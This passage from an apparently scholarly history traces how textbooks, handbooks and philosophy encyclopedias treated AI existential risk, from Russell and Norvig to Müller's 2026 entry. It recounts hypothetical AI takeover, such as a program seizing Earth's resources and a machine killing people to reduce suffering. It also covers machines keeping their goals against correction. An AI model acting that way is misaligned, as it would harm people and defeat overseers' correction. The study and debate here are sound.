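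Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. By then the institute employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. It had won money and public influence, but it had become an odd thing for a philosophy faculty to manage.

The Global Priorities Institute was more conventional and published widely in philosophy journals, but it closed at the end of July 2025. CSER has outlasted both and is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Price, who was also academic director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, had retired by July 2024, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Huw Price* (2024).

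## Textbooks, handbooks and encyclopedias

Both of the Oxford institutes have closed, but a subject can outlive its institutes if it is covered in the books students learn from. Journal referees judge whether a paper is sound and adds something new, while the editor of a handbook or encyclopedia decides what a student ought to know, and may include an argument that most specialists reject. Inclusion is less impartial than it looks, because editors usually ask someone who already works on a subject to write about it.

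### The standard AI textbook

The most widely used of these books, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is for computer scientists rather than philosophers. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell recalls that the first edition, which he and Peter Norvig published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". It pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions.

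The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010) was more definite about AI risk. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used the book, and its section on ethics listed six risks. Five, such as people losing their jobs or having too much leisure, got a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race, got three and a half pages.

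Russell and Norvig asked why an AI might be more dangerous than other software. The AI might be wrong about the world, like a missile defence system that mistakes something harmless for an attack and launches a counterattack that kills billions. It might also have the wrong goal. Suppose its designers tell it to minimise human suffering, and that an ordinary year of life contains one unit of suffering and a sudden death ten. Anyone with more than ten years to live would suffer less by dying now, so the machine would kill them. Russell and Norvig give no numbers, but they reach the same conclusion because people find ways to suffer even in paradise.

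Russell and Norvig thought the most serious danger was that a machine might develop unintended behaviour as it learned, and they quoted Good on the intelligence explosion. They also cited Omohundro's argument that even a chess program could be dangerous, and a similar example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a program meant to solve the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

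Russell and Norvig credited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter with the idea that designers should build in friendliness from the start, under a system of "checks and balances". This is a loose summary, because Yudkowsky was more interested in getting one machine's goals right and keeping them stable. Russell and Norvig saw a problem with stable goals. If people in 1800 had built a very powerful AI with the morals of their time, they wrote, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take away women's right to vote. But they also worried that a machine that revises its own values might notice that people accept killing insects, partly because insects have primitive brains, and conclude by the same reasoning that it may kill people.

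The textbook therefore introduced students to three of the four claims: the intelligence explosion, instrumental convergence and, through the example about suffering, something close to fragility. Bostrom had not yet named the fourth, the orthogonality thesis. The insect example raises a different worry from Bostrom's because the machine does harm by reasoning about morality rather than by ignoring it, though a Kantian could reply that it reasons badly.

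These pages come in the second-to-last chapter, and many courses probably never reached them. They are good evidence of what two leading AI researchers thought students should know, but weaker evidence of what students learned. Russell later became much more critical of the book. The NZ Herald reported that he was writing a new edition in which he admitted that they "got it all wrong". He mainly objected that the field had assumed designers could give a machine a complete and correct objective.

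### The Cambridge Handbook

The *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, came out in June 2014. Its chapter on ethics, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), is mostly not about superintelligence.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with the example of a bank that uses a program to judge mortgage applications. The bank hides the applicants' race from the program, but the program approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If it is a neural network, nobody may be able to find out why. If it is a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of simple tests, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of people who once lived in poor areas. They conclude that programs that take over people's decisions should be open to inspection, predictable and hard to manipulate, and that some person should be answerable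 when they fail.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky then turn to AI that can work in many fields. The makers of a toaster can think through what will happen inside it, but the programmers of Deep Blue could not predict its moves and could be confident only that those moves would tend to lead to a win. The makers of a general AI would be in a similar position. They could not check its behaviour in every situation it might meet, so they would have to check what it is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly but assures everyone that it is safe.

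About half the chapter concerns what people might owe to machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that if two beings work in the same way and have the same experiences, it makes no moral difference whether they are made of silicon or carbon. They also raise questions that never come up with human beings, such as how to punish a copy of a person's mind that a computer runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. If the copy commits a crime that carries four years in prison, it will experience 4,000 years if the court goes by the calendar, but will be free in a day and a half if the court goes by the time the copy experiences.

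The chapter discusses superintelligence last, in about four of the 17 pages of MIRI's version. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe Good's intelligence explosion and reject Kurzweil's claim that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". Like Yudkowsky in 2008, they expect a machine with good goals to want to keep them, but here they use the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

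A machine that keeps its good goals would also keep its mistaken ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting machine with the morals of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Most random changes to its morals would have made them worse. Programming in an improved version of Greek ethics would not have been enough either, so they advise against doing the same with our own. They ask what strategy we would want Archimedes to follow if we could not tell him what he was doing wrong, and how his machine could have recognised our rejection of slavery as moral progress and not just a change.

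Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the problem better than Russell and Norvig do, but the problem is harder than it looks. We call the changes since Archimedes's time progress because we judge them by our own standards, and he might have called some of them decline. Kantians think reason could settle such a disagreement, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not consider this possibility.

Their practical advice has mostly gone unused. They suggested that AI based on probability theory would be more likely to keep its goals predictable than AI based on simulated evolution, and admitted that this was controversial. AI researchers instead chose neural networks, which the chapter's first example describes as hard to inspect.

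Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not name orthogonality or instrumental convergence, though they cite Omohundro and warn against asking what "AIs" in general will be like. The chapter presents superintelligence as one of several ethical problems with AI. Its suggestions for further reading include no critic of the idea, only Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* and two works by Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

### Anthologies and a magazine article

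Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson's *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2011) is the main anthology of machine ethics. It has more than 500 pages, but it discusses the possibility that machines would redesign themselves only near the end, in a 12-page chapter by J. Storrs Hall called "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines".

Susan Schneider's *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2009), an anthology that uses stories and films to teach philosophy, reprinted a piece by Kurzweil on the singularity and the 2003 paper in which Bostrom described a machine that maximises paperclips. The 2016 edition added Chalmers's article, so a first-year student could read a professional philosopher's argument for the intelligence explosion. But an anthology subtitled "From Time Travel to Superintelligence" would not have changed the mind of anyone who already thought the subject was science fiction.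 Chalmers had suspected that this impression put academics off.

In 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom published the seven-page *Why We Need Friendly AI* in *Think*, a Cambridge journal subtitled "Philosophy for Everyone". They argue that people will not always be the most intelligent agents on Earth and that the machines that take over may not share our values. They say the change could be sudden because of self-improvement or what they call a computing overhang, which could happen if computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence remains very hard to write.

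For example, suppose a computer that could run one human-level mind costs a million dollars, its price halves every two years, and programmers take another 20 years to write the software. The price will have halved ten times, to about $1,000, so when the first program is finished, a million dollars could run a thousand copies of it. This argument does not require any machine to improve itself, so it may persuade people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion. Its weakness is that it assumes the program would need no more computing power than people expected, whereas today's AI systems needed enormous amounts as soon as they appeared.

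Academic philosophers were slow to answer the article. Robert Boyles and Jeremiah Joaquin published "a friendly reply" in the journal *AI & Society* in 2020, six years after it appeared.

### Silence in the encyclopedias

Many philosophers first look up an unfamiliar subject in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which is written by specialists. At the end of 2015 it had no entry on AI in general or on the ethics of AI, though it had entries on narrower subjects such as Searle's Chinese room. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* published its entry on the ethics of AI in 2021.

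The Stanford editors had not yet published a general entry on AI, so this absence does not show that philosophers had rejected the classical arguments. Better evidence comes from an unpublished draft written for the encyclopedia in 2006 by Selmer Bringsjord, who later called belief in the singularity a kind of faith. Its section on the future of AI discusses predictions of superhuman machines but does not mention Good, Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

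Bringsjord instead treated an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy as the standard source for a dark view of AI. Joy had borrowed an argument from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. If people let the machines decide, they would come to depend on them so much that switching them off would amount to suicide. If a small elite kept control, it would have no use for everybody else and might get rid of them. Bringsjord thought the argument looked invalid. The first half resembles Dennett's later worry about handing authority to machines, and neither half depends on machines having their own goals.

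### The Stanford entries of 2018 and 2020

The Stanford entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, keeps much of the section on the future from the draft of 12 years earlier. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu still discuss Joy and the Unabomber, but they now call Joy's reasoning "amateurish" and ask what professional philosophers have to say. They answer with Good, Chalmers and Bostrom. They also say readers may be surprised by a "stunning resurgence" of serious thought about the singularity.

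They give Chalmers's argument as three premises and a conclusion, leaving out his time limits and his clause about defeaters. They say the argument seems to be valid but decline to judge the premises. They complain that neither Good nor Chalmers explains rigorously how one class of machine could create a more powerful one. They also briefly repeat Bringsjord's 2012 objection, based on the theory of computation, which Chalmers had already answered.

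Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present Bostrom's argument in a single quotation, in which he says that the first superintelligence could easily have goals unlike ours and would probably have reason to acquire unlimited resources. The quotation includes both the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, but students would not learn what the theses are called or that anyone disputed them. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu thought the argument's weakest premise was that a superintelligence would arrive.

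Bringsjord and Govindarajulu were firmer about Searle. They wrote that a machine able to play chess and *Jeopardy!* "can certainly play the game of war", and that pointing out that it was not conscious would do its victims little good. Bringsjord was one of the strongest sceptics about the singularity, so this is stronger evidence against Searle's argument than the same point from MIRI. A commenter on the forum post *Artificial intelligence new entry at Stanford Encyclopedia* still called the entry's section on superhuman AI "predictably sneery". That is a fair description of how it treats Moravec, whom Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call "Pollyannaish", but less so of how it treats Bostrom.

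Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which the encyclopedia published on 30 April 2020, explains the orthogonality thesis by name. Müller cites Bostrom's 2012 paper, Armstrong's defence of it and *Superintelligence*, and contrasts them with the Kantian view, citing Gewirth and Chalmers. He also mentions Danaher's comparison with theism and illustrates the problem of specifying goals with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His summary overstates the thesis by describing rationality and morality as "entirely independent dimensions", since Bostrom claimed only that nearly any combination of intelligence and goals is possible.

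The singularity came last of the ten debates in Müller's encyclopedia entry, after subjects such as privacy, bias and employment. He thought the assumptions behind the idea had not been investigated in detail, but that it deserved discussion even if a singularity was very unlikely, because those who reject it might be wrong. The entry shows that the encyclopedia's editors were willing to include the subject, but not that philosophers outside Müller's circle had become interested, since he had organised the conferences on it and surveyed experts with Bostrom. Students could now find the main objections beside the arguments.

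The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists the singularity, along with space colonisation, among long-term issues that start in the 2100s. The typical expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey expected superintelligence well before then.

### The subject in 2026

Müller rewrote his entry in early 2026. He now quotes the orthogonality thesis in full, names instrumental convergence, and cites his paper with Cannon against the classical argument and Dung's reply. He writes that more has probably appeared on the ethics of AI since early 2020 than in all the time before, and that mainstream philosophy journals that "used to ignore AI and computing" now publish papers on it. There is also now a textbook on the subject, Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025).

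Journals now print full exchanges about AI catastrophe, such as the one in *Philosophy of AI* where Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to four commentaries on their paper about "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive AI. Progress might stall, people might ban further development, AI might share our values, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of these had an even chance of failing given that those before it had failed, the chance that all four would fail would be one in 16. Dung objected that there may be other ways to survive, such as good AIs restraining bad ones, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle but thought they had covered most of the plausible ways. They compared the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons the friend might not.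 Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that anger over lost jobs could lead to a ban on AI research. Cappelen and colleagues doubted this because protests against automation have usually only delayed it, although they noted that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.
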